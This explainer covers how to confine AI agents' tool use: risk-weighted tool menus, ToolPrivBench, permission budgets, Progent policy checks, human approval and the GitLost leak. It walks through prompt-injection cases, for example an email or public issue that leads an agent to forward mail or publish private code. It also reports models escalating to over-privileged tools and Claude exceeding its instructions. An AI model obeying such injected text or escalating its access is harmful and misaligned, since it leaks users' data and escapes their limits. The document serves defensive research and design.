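A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The operator sets λ, which determines how many extra steps the software will take to avoid risk. A single step with a high-risk tool scores 1 + 4λ, and a path of six low-risk steps scores 6, so the software chooses the longer path once λ exceeds 1.25.

The software then withholds any medium- or high-risk tool on the path until a trusted step has established that its use is authorised. In one task, the user wants to answer an email about a budget, so the path is to search for the email, read it, draft a reply and send it. send_email stays hidden until an earlier step has confirmed the recipient. If the task is only to summarise the email, send_email never appears.

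Iyer and Babu built a benchmark with 100 tools. They wrote three injected instructions for each of 80 tasks in which a dangerous tool looks attractive too early, giving 240 trials per method. A scripted agent obeyed any injection that named a visible tool. With all tools visible, every attack succeeded. Showing only the tools that could run at that point cut the success rate to 75%, causal filtering without risk levels cut it to 25%, and the full method cut it to zero. With seven hosted models, from Claude Opus 4 to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, the rate was also 25% under causal filtering without risk levels and zero under the full method.

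The zeros follow almost by definition, because an agent cannot call a hidden tool if the runtime enforces the menu. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that the 25% also comes from the benchmark's design, since 20 of the 80 tasks contain a shortcut that exposes the tool. The failures are more informative. With λ at 0.5, the method blocked half of the tasks that needed an authorised action. When the attacker's text could supply the authorisation, the attack success rate rose back to 25%.

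The contracts deserve the same suspicion, because in the benchmark, reading an email establishes approval for deleting it. The path search still hides the delete tool from a task that only needs a summary, but such an approval adds no further protection.

The method also needs a machine-readable goal, which the benchmark supplies for each task. A real deployment would have to translate "deal with this invoice" into a list of facts. If the list included "payment released", the search would look for a way to release the payment, and if it left out "supplier answered", the reply tool might never appear. The method also does not check tool arguments, so a correctly authorised send_email call could still contain the wrong text.

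Surapani and colleagues describe the same difficulty for systems that derive permissions from a request in ordinary language. The request may be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. They want researchers to measure false refusals, delays and the burden on users, as well as the share of attacks prevented. The company can avoid most of the difficulty with the invoice assistant, because the task is the same every time and a person can write the list of tools once.

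### Whether models choose the weaker tool

Many menus will still contain more than one tool that can do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that tests which one a model chooses. Each of its 544 scenarios has a task and six simulated tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher. Any of the six can complete the task alone.

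In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's manager in a company's records. The weaker tools do it through the personnel system, which validates and logs the change. One of the stronger tools writes straight to the employee database, and another uses master credentials to update every company directory. The researchers had two language models check that every tool could do the task, and human reviewers then removed unclear cases.

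The agent gets up to five turns. The weaker tools can return temporary errors unrelated to privilege, such as a lost connection, and the agent may then retry, switch tools or stop. Yang and colleagues count a case as over-privileged if the agent uses a stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of cases. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, followed by LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

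GPT-5.2 wrongly chose a stronger tool in 53 of 544 scenarios (9.7%), mostly after weaker tools had failed. It did so at once in only 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A test in which every tool worked the first time would have missed most of these mistakes.

The kind of extra power also mattered. Qwen3-8B chose the stronger tool in 87.1% of the scenarios where that tool bypassed a safeguard such as validation or approval, but in 37.4% of those where the tool affected more people or resources than necessary. For a company that relies on approvals, the tendency to choose tools that bypass safeguards is the worse of the two.

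Yang and colleagues tried three remedies. One was ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but its effect did not carry over to over-privileged tool use. The training cut Ministral-8B's harmfulness score on a separate test from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its over-privileged use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, over-privileged use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, because the requests in ToolPrivBench are not harmful.

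An instruction to prefer minimal permissions helped, but less once tools had failed. Training aimed at the problem worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong choices to 27.0%, with little loss on general tests. The training scenarios were new but designed like those in the benchmark, so the model may do worse with tools of a different kind.

ToolPrivBench is a simulation with clear-cut choices. Real tools overlap only partly, and the most powerful one is sometimes necessary. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that the benchmark's reviewers discarded cases with ambiguous differences in privilege, so the benchmark cannot show what a model does when neither of two tools is clearly weaker. Newer models released since then may also have different rates.

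### Telling the model how powerful each tool is

A model may choose badly because the tool descriptions don't show which tool is more powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding a note to each description that gave the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted the notes without seeing which tools the benchmark counted as stronger. An independent rater agreed with the class for 82% of sampled tools.

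The researchers ran all 544 scenarios on eight models. The first call to each weaker tool failed, and a second call to the same tool succeeded. The researchers gave the models the notes, the instruction to prefer minimal permissions, both, or neither. The last two columns of this table show the share of tasks that a model finished without using any stronger tool.

| Model | Over-privileged: nothing added | Notes | Instruction | Both | Finished safely: nothing added | Both |
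|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
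| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The notes reduced over-privileged use on every model with much room to improve. This reduction came from the notes' content, since notes in the same format about response times reduced over-privileged use on none of the eight models and raised it significantly on two. The costs did not have to be exact. In a smaller test on the two Qwen3 models, the notes kept most of their effect after the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers.

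The benchmark's measure overstates how much the notes help, because it stops counting the use of a stronger tool once the agent has tried each weaker one. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. With nothing added, it tried one weaker tool, got an error and switched to a stronger one. With only the notes, it tried all three weaker tools once and then used the same stronger tool. With both the notes and the instruction, it called the first weaker tool again, and that worked. Across all scenarios, the notes cut this model's premature use of stronger tools by 19.3 percentage points but raised its later use of them by 15.1.

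A model with a low rate may also be failing to finish its tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the tasks with nothing added, mostly because it tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That is safe, but a company would want it to try again. Llama-3.1-8B often called tools that did not exist. Its rate was 12.9% in this study and 55.9% in the original benchmark, so small differences in set-up can apparently change a model's score a lot.

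When every tool worked on the first try, the two Qwen3 models used a stronger tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. This suggests that having the runtime retry temporary failures would prevent many of the situations in which the model escalates. Retrying an order lookup is harmless, but retrying a payment batch is safe only if the payment system recognises repeated requests.

Parkinson and colleagues describe the notes as a lightweight complement to enforcement. The company should write the notes itself, because an attacker who controls a tool's description could assign a low cost to a dangerous tool.

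### Making extra access expensive

The notes in that study gave each tool a fixed cost but enforced nothing. Elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and colleagues proposed in the paper with the earlier GitHub assistant example, goes further. The agent permanently holds a small baseline of access and can borrow more within limits set by its owner. A ceiling prohibits certain operations and combinations outright.

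Borrowed access uses up a budget. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The agent pays for every minute it holds the access:

cost per minute = s × Σ (h × weight)

The factor h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The factor s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something outside. In this example, s is 1.5 with one of the three present and 3 with two, and the system refuses the third. A session keeps these properties after the access expires, because the model's context may still contain what it read.

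In the paper's example, a coding agent has to repair a failing build in a public repository, with a budget of 600 units that refills by 5 per minute. Read access uses 1.5 units per minute, and read and write access together use 12. The agent starts with read access, asks for write access six minutes later, and gives up both after another six minutes, using 93 units in total. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

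In a second task, a public issue contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to one private repository after another, and the repeated requests raise the cost from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute. By the ninth request, the agent can no longer pay. The owner then sees a single request for 22 repositories, which looks odd for an agent meant to summarise issues. The ceiling blocks publication throughout, because the session already contains untrusted input and private data.

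These figures come from a simulation whose parameters the researchers chose for illustration. But the budget sets a firm limit if every route to a resource goes through the system that issues access. Starting from a full budget, an agent can use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in an hour, unless the owner adds more. Since each unit covers at most one minute of reading access to one resource, the budget also limits how much access the agent can hold. Reading a secret takes only seconds, though, so the researchers would put irreversible actions under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

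If the envelope or budget is too small, the agent keeps stopping to consult its owner, and if it is too large, it hardly restrains a misled agent. An attacker can also drain the budget to block legitimate work, or use the visible costs to find out which resources are sensitive. The study of fixed notes suggests that models respond to costs, but nobody has yet tested whether they respond sensibly to costs that change by the minute, or whether an enforced budget improves their choices.

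The scheme would suit a coding agent, whose needs vary from task to task. It would be less useful for the invoice assistant, which drafts a batch for almost every invoice. Under the proposal, if the assistant borrowed the drafting tool that regularly, the system would suggest that the owner add it to the baseline.

### What to leave on the menu

A company can leave a choice to the model if the result of the worst option would be acceptable. For example, the invoice assistant can decide whether to read a second message before looking up the order, or whether to ask the supplier for a missing order number. A poor decision would waste some time, and an attacker who influenced it would gain little.

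Good average behaviour is not enough for a tool that can release payments. With both the notes and the instruction, GPT-5.2 still used a stronger tool at some point in 2.4% of scenarios. At that rate, an assistant that faced such a choice 200 times a day would use a stronger tool about five times a day. The benchmark's frequent errors probably make this estimate too high for ordinary work, but nobody in these scenarios was trying to mislead the model. An attacker who manages to mislead it can aim for the most powerful available tool every time.

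The company should therefore remove free-form SQL, open recipient fields, bank account numbers and the release of batches from the assistant's tools, whatever model it uses. The assistant then can't make the occasional refund involving a supplier, but a clerk can start a separate task with a tool that refunds one named payment and is removed from the menu when the task ends.

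## Checking each call outside the model, and when to ask a person

Even a carefully designed tool can accept a call that is right for one invoice and wrong for another. The invoice assistant has to draft payment batches, but a draft for 12,400 euros is a costly mistake if the supplier charged 1,240. A policy check is software outside the model that checks each call before it takes effect and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person.

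### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a limit

If a developer tells the model never to draft more than 5,000 euros without asking, the model will usually obey. But the instruction sits in the same input as the supplier's email, and nothing stops the call if the model follows the email instead. By Silverlock's standard, the instruction is not a boundary, because someone can talk their way past it.

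Christodorescu and colleagues contrast the model with the no-execute bit, a processor feature that marks a region of memory as data so that the processor never runs its contents as instructions. Other defences can build on that bit because it works every time, whereas a model only usually follows its instructions.

An agent can also lose its instructions during a long task, because its software often condenses older messages into a summary when the model's input fills up. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which such summaries kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. It also cites a study of the rule files that developers write for agents, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software around the model. Those rules worked only as long as they stayed in the model's input and the model followed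 them.

The instruction is still worth writing, because a model that knows the limit makes fewer calls that the software has to refuse.

### Checking every access

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. An agent's runtime would violate this principle if, after a crash, it repeated an unfinished call without checking it again.

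The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. If the system remembers an earlier decision, it has to update that decision when someone's authority changes. For example, if the runtime looks up a clerk's rights at nine and the company withdraws them at noon, the runtime must not rely on the nine o'clock answer for a payment request at one.

A policy for an agent should list the calls it may make and refuse all others. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for refusing by default because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to permit a call the agent needs, the task fails and somebody complains. When a policy lists forbidden calls instead, the agent can make any call the administrator forgot to include, and people may not notice the omission until an attacker does.

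### Where the check can sit

| Place | What it can judge | Route around it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | The tool, its arguments and the task | A command tool that opens its own network connection |
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Calls that pass through the gateway | Tools built into the agent, and direct connections |
| The network exit | The destination, and sometimes the operation | A harmful request to a permitted destination |
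| The workflow engine | Which workflow runs, and with what inputs | Another credential for the same service |
| The service | The operation and the account behind it | A harmful request that the account may make |

Complete mediation is a reason to put the check in the service, because every route to the service's data ends there. But the service usually has the least information about the task. When the workflow engine drafts a batch through the finance team's account, the payment system can check that the account may draft batches, but it has no record that the clerk asked about order 4471. The agent's own software has the order number, so it can refuse a draft for any other order.

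Gateways appeal to companies that cannot change an agent's code. Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal, a security vendor, recommended one at the October 2026 event that MeriTalk covered, saying "You can't expect the model to protect itself". His gateway would monitor what goes in and out and let staff interrupt the agent's access. A gateway cannot control traffic that bypasses it, so the company also has to block direct connections.

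Silverlock recommends checks in both the agent's software and the network, built so that a bug in one does not disable the other. A network check would stop a command tool from contacting an unknown server, but it often cannot tell drafting a payment from releasing one if both requests go to the payment system. The two checks usually read the same policy, so an error in the policy defeats both. Both should refuse calls when they cannot reach the policy.

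The request that runs must be the one the check approved, wherever the check sits. If the software approves a payment to supplier S-208 before looking up the bank account, someone can change the account in between and receive the money. Silverlock's remedy is to assemble the complete request first, including the recipient, then freeze it, check it and send exactly that version. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes ZTAC, a system that checks again at the moment of use whether the operation reaches the object the system authorised.

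### How Progent decides

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a research system that places such a check between an agent and its tools. A policy is a set of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool when the call's arguments meet given conditions. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern.

When the agent makes a call, Progent collects the rules for that tool and checks the ones that forbid calls before the ones that allow them. The first rule whose conditions hold determines whether the call goes ahead, and Progent refuses a call that matches no rule. After refusing a call, it can end the run, ask the user or return an error message that lets the agent continue. Progent decides whether to allow a call without using a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

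Language models do write the policies, because nobody could write one by hand for every request. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do what Alice's email "TODOs for the week" says:

1. A model reads the request and the list of tools. It writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The agent finds the email, which asks it to summarise recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack.
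3. A model decides whether such a search could justify a new policy. It sees the call but not the result, so text in the email cannot influence this decision.
4. If the answer is yes, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy. This one adds reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack.
5. Progent finds that the proposal widens the agent's access, so it needs approval.
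6. The agent learns that the Slack name is "alice". The next proposal limits posts to that name, and Progent applies it automatically because it only narrows access.
7. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the policy-writing model is fooled and proposes to allow this, Progent again detects a widening. The approver can refuse, and the agent's attempt to send the mail fails.

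Progent detects a widening with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ narrows the old one, or leaves it unchanged, if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

The solver looks for a counterexample, a call that P′ allows and P does not. Suppose the old policy allows drafts of up to 5,000 euros for supplier S-208. If the new policy only lowers the limit to 1,000 euros, the solver finds no counterexample. If it also allows any supplier, the solver can find one, such as a 500-euro draft for S-209. Progent treats that second change as a widening even though the limit went down.

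Between approvals, the policies therefore satisfy

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It guarantees that an agent's access grows only if an approver accepts the change. The initial policy may still be broad, and the approver may accept changes carelessly.

A company can add generic rules that apply to every task, and Progent tests these before the task's own policy. A generic rule that forbids or allows a call overrides the task's policy, so the task's policy can't narrow a generic permission. Calls that no generic rule covers pass to the task's policy, which may allow them. The company should therefore write its firm limits as forbidding rules and grant generic permissions sparingly.

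### One rule for the invoice assistant

Written in plain notation, a rule for the invoice on order 4471 could look like this:

```text
allow draft_payment_batch
  when order_number == 4471
   and amount > 0
   and amount <= 5000
```

Suppose the supplier charged 1,240 euros and the model requests a draft for order 4471 with that amount. The software finds one rule for the tool, confirms that all three of its conditions hold, and passes the call to the workflow engine.

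If the model misreads the decimal point and requests 12,400 euros, the last condition fails. No other rule covers the tool, so the software refuses the call and tells the model that the amount exceeds the limit. The rule also requires a positive amount because it would otherwise accept a draft of minus 3,000 euros, which the payment system might treat as a refund.

The rule cannot detect a wrong amount below the limit. If a forged invoice is for 4,900 euros, the draft passes unless the software also compares it with the order. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot prevent attacks of this kind, which stay within the access the task needs.

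When Progent refuses a call, its standard message encourages the agent to try other arguments. An agent trying to complete its task could then split 12,400 euros into three drafts that each pass the check. Preventing this requires a rule that takes earlier actions into account.

### Progent's results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, which was also used to test AgenTRIM's tool filter, simulates banking, Slack, travel and office environments. Each attack test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, according to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026). The benchmark checks whether the attack succeeded by inspecting the calls and the final state of the environment. It measures completion of the user's task separately, because a defence that blocked everything would stop every attack but be useless.

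With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Without updates to the first policy, it cut the share to 2.5%. Shi and colleagues' chart and description show that, across several agent models, task completion stayed the same or fell marginally when nobody attacked. It rose under attack, because the agent could continue with the user's task after Progent refused a call.

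On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The researchers doubt that a person could have identified them without knowing which tools to trust.

These results are good, but they show little about the solver. In the main tests, Progent automatically approved every widening, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's findings blocked nothing. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies. The researchers also planted text designed to make the policy writer allow the attack, and attacks succeeded only slightly more often.

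No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every change that widened it. The researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow unrestricted money transfers and would reject a malicious address. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, but the AgentDojo tests had a generic rule that allowed harmless reading tools for every task. A company that also restricts reading can expect more approval requests.

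The benchmark also suits Progent because many of its requests already describe the goal clearly. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge in *AgentDojo* (2024) that their attacks were relatively simple, too. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in which outside text sometimes contains instructions the agent should follow. A first policy will more often be too narrow for such tasks, so Progent would rely more on the updates and the approver.

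### Who should write the policy

Administrators know which limits apply to the whole company, but not what each user will ask for. A policy broad enough for every task lets many attacks through, and one written for a single task blocks other tasks. Silverlock also points out that policy owners may grant too much to avoid support requests. Rules are also easy to get wrong, as the missing lower bound in the payment example shows. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this objection to Progent, whose guarantees depend on the quality of its policies.

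The same paper warns that hostile text could loosen Progent's policy during an update, but it seems to describe an earlier version of Progent. In the current version, the solver detects the loosening, so the warning applies where the approver accepts changes automatically or without reading them.

Users know what they want done, but many write rules to get rid of interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule that allowed some shell commands to run without asking. Another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, and 5% allowed every command. Allowing Python is nearly as broad as allowing everything, because a Python program can run any command. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 43% and 5% are shares of all users or of those who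 had written a rule, but either way broad rules were common.

A model can write a narrow policy for each request in seconds if the request can be trusted, as Progent assumes. But suppose a clerk pastes a supplier's covering note into the request, and the note contains instructions to register new bank details and release the payment today. The model may take both as part of the task and write a first policy that allows them. The solver won't reject this policy, because it only compares each later policy with the one before it, and any later policy that stays within the broad first one counts as a narrowing. The same thing can happen when an incoming email starts a task automatically. If another agent wrote the request, the software would need to check it against what the user originally asked.

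Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that can influence a decision from information that can grant access. For example, the software may use an invoice to determine which order to look up, but the invoice should not be able to give the assistant access to a new operation.

For the invoice assistant, administrators can write the rules that forbid actions and a template for the task. Ordinary software can then fill in the order number after confirming that the order belongs to the sender, so no model needs to write any of the policy. A general office assistant's tasks are too varied for templates, so a model-written policy within fixed company limits is probably the best available choice. If the tasks are sensitive, a person should also review the first policy, because the solver cannot check that one.

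### Agents that use screens and browsers

Rules that check a call's arguments work when the arguments show what the call will do. An agent that operates a payment website through a browser may have only tools such as "click" and "type". A click at position 640, 410 might save a draft or release a batch of payments, depending on what the page shows. A rule that allows clicks at that position can become dangerous when the website's designers move a button.

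Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot handle such agents, and suggest that future policies might confine clicks to a region of the screen. That would keep an agent inside one application but would not allow one button while blocking another in the same window.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe another approach, ceLLMate, which checks the messages that the browser sends to the website. Whatever the agent clicks, releasing a batch has to produce a request to the payment system, and that request is more stable than the position of a button. To interpret each request, ceLLMate relies on information from the website's developers, which many websites don't supply.

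A company can often avoid the problem by giving the agent an API tool instead of a browser. If the website has no API, the agent's account there should not have permission to release payments, so the service can refuse the request however the agent makes it.

### When to ask a person

Approval suits calls that are sometimes necessary and too risky to allow automatically. Reversibility matters most, because a person can correct a bad draft later but cannot recall an email. The amount and the recipient then determine how much harm a mistake could do. For the invoice assistant, the verdicts might be these:

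| Call | Can the company undo it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the invoice's order | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Draft up to 5,000 euros for the order's supplier | Yes, until someone releases the batch | Allow |
| Draft a larger amount for that supplier | Yes, until someone releases the batch | Ask |
| Send a prepared reply to the supplier's registered address | No, but it reveals little | Allow |
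| Send a reply in the model's own words | No | Ask |
| Send anything to another address | No | Refuse |
| Release a batch | Usually not | Refuse |

Asking a person about a large draft payment is useful even though someone already has to release each batch in the payment system. That person sees the payment among many others, while a separate question can show it next to its invoice. If the assistant tries to release a batch, the check refuses without asking anyone, because the assistant never needs to do this and asking would only give someone a chance to approve it by mistake.

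Suppose the company handles 200 invoices a day, 10 of them above the limit, and 10 suppliers need an unusual reply. Under the table's rules, a person would get 20 questions a day, compared with 400 if they were asked about every draft and every reply.

The question also has to describe what will happen. A clerk who is asked "Draft a payment of 7,300 euros to supplier S-208 for order 4471, which was for 730 euros?" can see the error, but couldn't see it if asked only "Allow the assistant to use draft_payment_batch?" Software should build the description from the actual request, because a misled model could describe a harmful payment as routine.

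### What the 93% figure shows

Advocates of fewer prompts often cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of permission requests. It comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which presents a feature that replaces most prompts with an automatic check. Anthropic doesn't report how many users or prompts the figure covers, the period it covers, or a breakdown by type of action. In its August 2026 post, Anthropic put the share at 97%, again without describing the sample, so the two figures do not establish a trend.

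An approval rate doesn't measure carelessness, because a perfectly careful person would approve 93% of the requests if 93% were harmless. But most of these interruptions changed nothing, which gives people little reason to read the next one. Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual requests. That suggests people examine plans more closely, although someone may reject a plan because they dislike its design rather than because it is dangerous.

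A better measure is how often people approve something dangerous. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The company was testing a product it wanted to promote. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and people may be more careful on their own systems. Even so, the decline over a session fits Silverlock's warning that constant questions train people to click without reading, as he thinks Windows did with its User Account Control prompts.

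Anthropic's automatic check, a language model, blocked 89% of the same commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to allow a call. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had exceeded its instructions, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a user who wrote "Clean up the PR" had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic does not recommend the check as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

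A model that reviews calls can catch mistakes that no rule covers, but it can also make mistakes that are hard to predict. It should therefore review only calls that the fixed rules already permit. Claude Code sensibly stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

### Whether a person can stay involved throughout

US officials disagreed about this at the October 2026 event. Ajay Phogat, who advises the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said the "human has always to be in the loop", MeriTalk reported. Rojas, the Department of Agriculture official who would not give an agent his own privileges, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He wanted tools to do the work and report back, with restricted access and continuous monitoring.

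Anthropic's study partly supports Rojas, because it suggests that a person who approves everything eventually checks very little. But a report comes too late if the agent has already sent confidential records to the wrong address. Phogat's rule is sound for actions like that, and an agency can realistically follow it for them if it stops asking for approval of harmless ones. Neither official specified which actions should wait for a person, at least in MeriTalk's account.

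### Access for one action

When a person approves an unusual call, the software's simplest response is to change the policy. In Progent, once a wider policy is approved, it stays in force until a later update narrows it. If a clerk approves a 7,300-euro draft by raising the limit, the assistant may be able to create another draft for the same amount an hour later.

Temporary access avoids this by attaching the approval to one operation. For a large invoice on order 4502, it could work like this:

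1. The assistant requests a draft of 7,300 euros. The software refuses it for now and stores the complete request.
2. A clerk sees the order, the supplier and the amount, and approves.
3. The software creates a grant for exactly that request. The grant permits one use and expires ten minutes after the approval.
4. The credential broker compares the stored request with the grant and sends it if they match.
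5. The software marks the grant as used. A second attempt needs a new approval.

Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a system that ties approval to a standard description of the operation. The program that holds the credentials then carries out only the operation that matches this description. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording each approval in a log the agent cannot change, with an identifier and the number of times the software has used the approval.

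Silverlock is stricter about what a person may approve. In his design, a person can approve a risky action that is already within the task's limits, but anything beyond them requires a new task in a separate environment. Progent lets the same task continue with wider access. This is more convenient because the agent keeps its context, but that context may contain the hostile text that prompted the request. For an occasional change of bank details, starting again is safer and takes the clerk a few minutes.

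Even a short-lived grant can become outdated before it expires. Zhou and Zhang point out that a contact may change, or someone may withdraw an approval, while a message waits to be sent. The software should therefore check the grant when the action happens as well as when the clerk approves it.

A lost reply is harder to handle. If the payment system creates the batch but the connection fails before the reply arrives, the software can't determine whether the grant has been used. It can safely retry only if the payment system recognises repeated requests, for instance by a unique number that stays the same when a request is resent. Otherwise, the software should treat the grant as used and have the clerk look for the batch before approving a new one.

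## Preventing harmful combinations of permitted actions

The invoice assistant is allowed to read confidential mail and reply to suppliers. If an invoice contains a hidden request for a competitor's latest offer, the assistant can read the offer in one call and send it to the supplier in the next. A policy check that looks at each call separately would allow both, because neither breaks a rule on its own.

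A reviewer can look for such combinations by checking the operations in pairs, of which there are n(n − 1)/2 for n operations. The assistant could originally trigger 100 operations, which make 4,950 pairs. At two minutes a pair, the review would take 165 hours. The four operations the assistant needs make six pairs, which would take 12 minutes. Some harm takes three steps, and cutting the operations from 100 to four reduces the possible sets of three from 161,700 to four. The company should therefore remove unneeded operations before anyone looks for dangerous combinations.

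Some of the six remaining pairs are still dangerous. Reading mail and then replying can leak the mail, looking up an order and then replying can leak prices, and reading mail and then drafting a batch can turn a forged invoice into a payment. But processing an ordinary invoice requires all four operations, and therefore all six pairs, so the company can't forbid any pair without stopping the work. Instead, it has to control what passes from one operation to the next.

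### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes how an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison argues that people who connect tools to an agent themselves can stay safe only by avoiding the combination of all three.

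The three properties also make the review manageable, because a reviewer can check each of 100 operations for each property, which takes 300 checks, instead of examining 161,700 sets of three operations. One operation may have several of the properties. For example, reading a mailbox gives an agent both private data and untrusted content, because anyone can send mail to it. Ways to communicate are easy to overlook, since a tool that loads an image or shows the user a link can carry stolen data in the web address. Willison notes that vendors usually fixed reported attacks by blocking the route the data left by, but this doesn't protect someone who combines tools from several vendors.

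Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties, and can't start a new session with an empty context, should not act without a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta's properties cover more than Willison's because they include access to sensitive systems and changes of state. A forged invoice that leads to a payment therefore falls under Meta's rule even if no private data leaves the company.

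The invoice assistant has all three properties, and removing any of them causes difficulties. The company could accept mail only from trusted senders, but a registered supplier may be dishonest or have lost control of its mailbox. Without access to orders, the assistant couldn't check an invoice. The remaining property is C, which the company already limits by having a person approve free-form replies and release payment batches. Meta also suggests limiting an email agent to trusted recipients, but that doesn't help much here because the supplier who receives the reply may be the attacker.

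Meta's rule allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it can browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The change has to be one-way, because the agent's context then contains private data and possibly instructions from strangers. Meta also cautions that users may confirm warnings blindly, and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege. The rule doesn't distinguish between small and large actions, so drafting a batch and releasing one both count as a change of state.

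### A public issue that exposed private code

GitHub's Agentic Workflows feature lets an AI agent read issues, call tools and act on a code repository, following a developer's plain-text instructions. In July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed GitLost, an attack on this feature. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that an attacker could obtain private data by posting a single crafted issue in a public repository. *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* reports that the issue led the agent to fetch information from a private repository and post it in a public repository belonging to the same organisation. The attacker needed no coding skills or stolen credentials.

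All three parts of Willison's combination were present, and each has an ordinary use. An agent that helps the public has to read strangers' issues and reply where they can see it, and it may need to consult a second repository to find the answer. *GitInject* (2026) describes the same combination as typical of agents in automated build systems, which read outsiders' contributions while holding a token for the repository.

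SiliconANGLE called the flaw a critical vulnerability, whereas Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) called the affected workflow misconfigured. An administrator can prevent the leak by not giving an agent that answers strangers access to private repositories. But someone who reviews the settings one at a time could easily approve all of them.

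Four months earlier, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) had warned that a misled agent could leak secrets this way, by hiding them in public issues, pull requests and comments. It described an architecture that runs the agent in a container behind a firewall and sends its tool calls through a gateway. A firewall can block connections to an unknown server, but it doesn't stop the agent from leaking secrets in a comment it is allowed to post.

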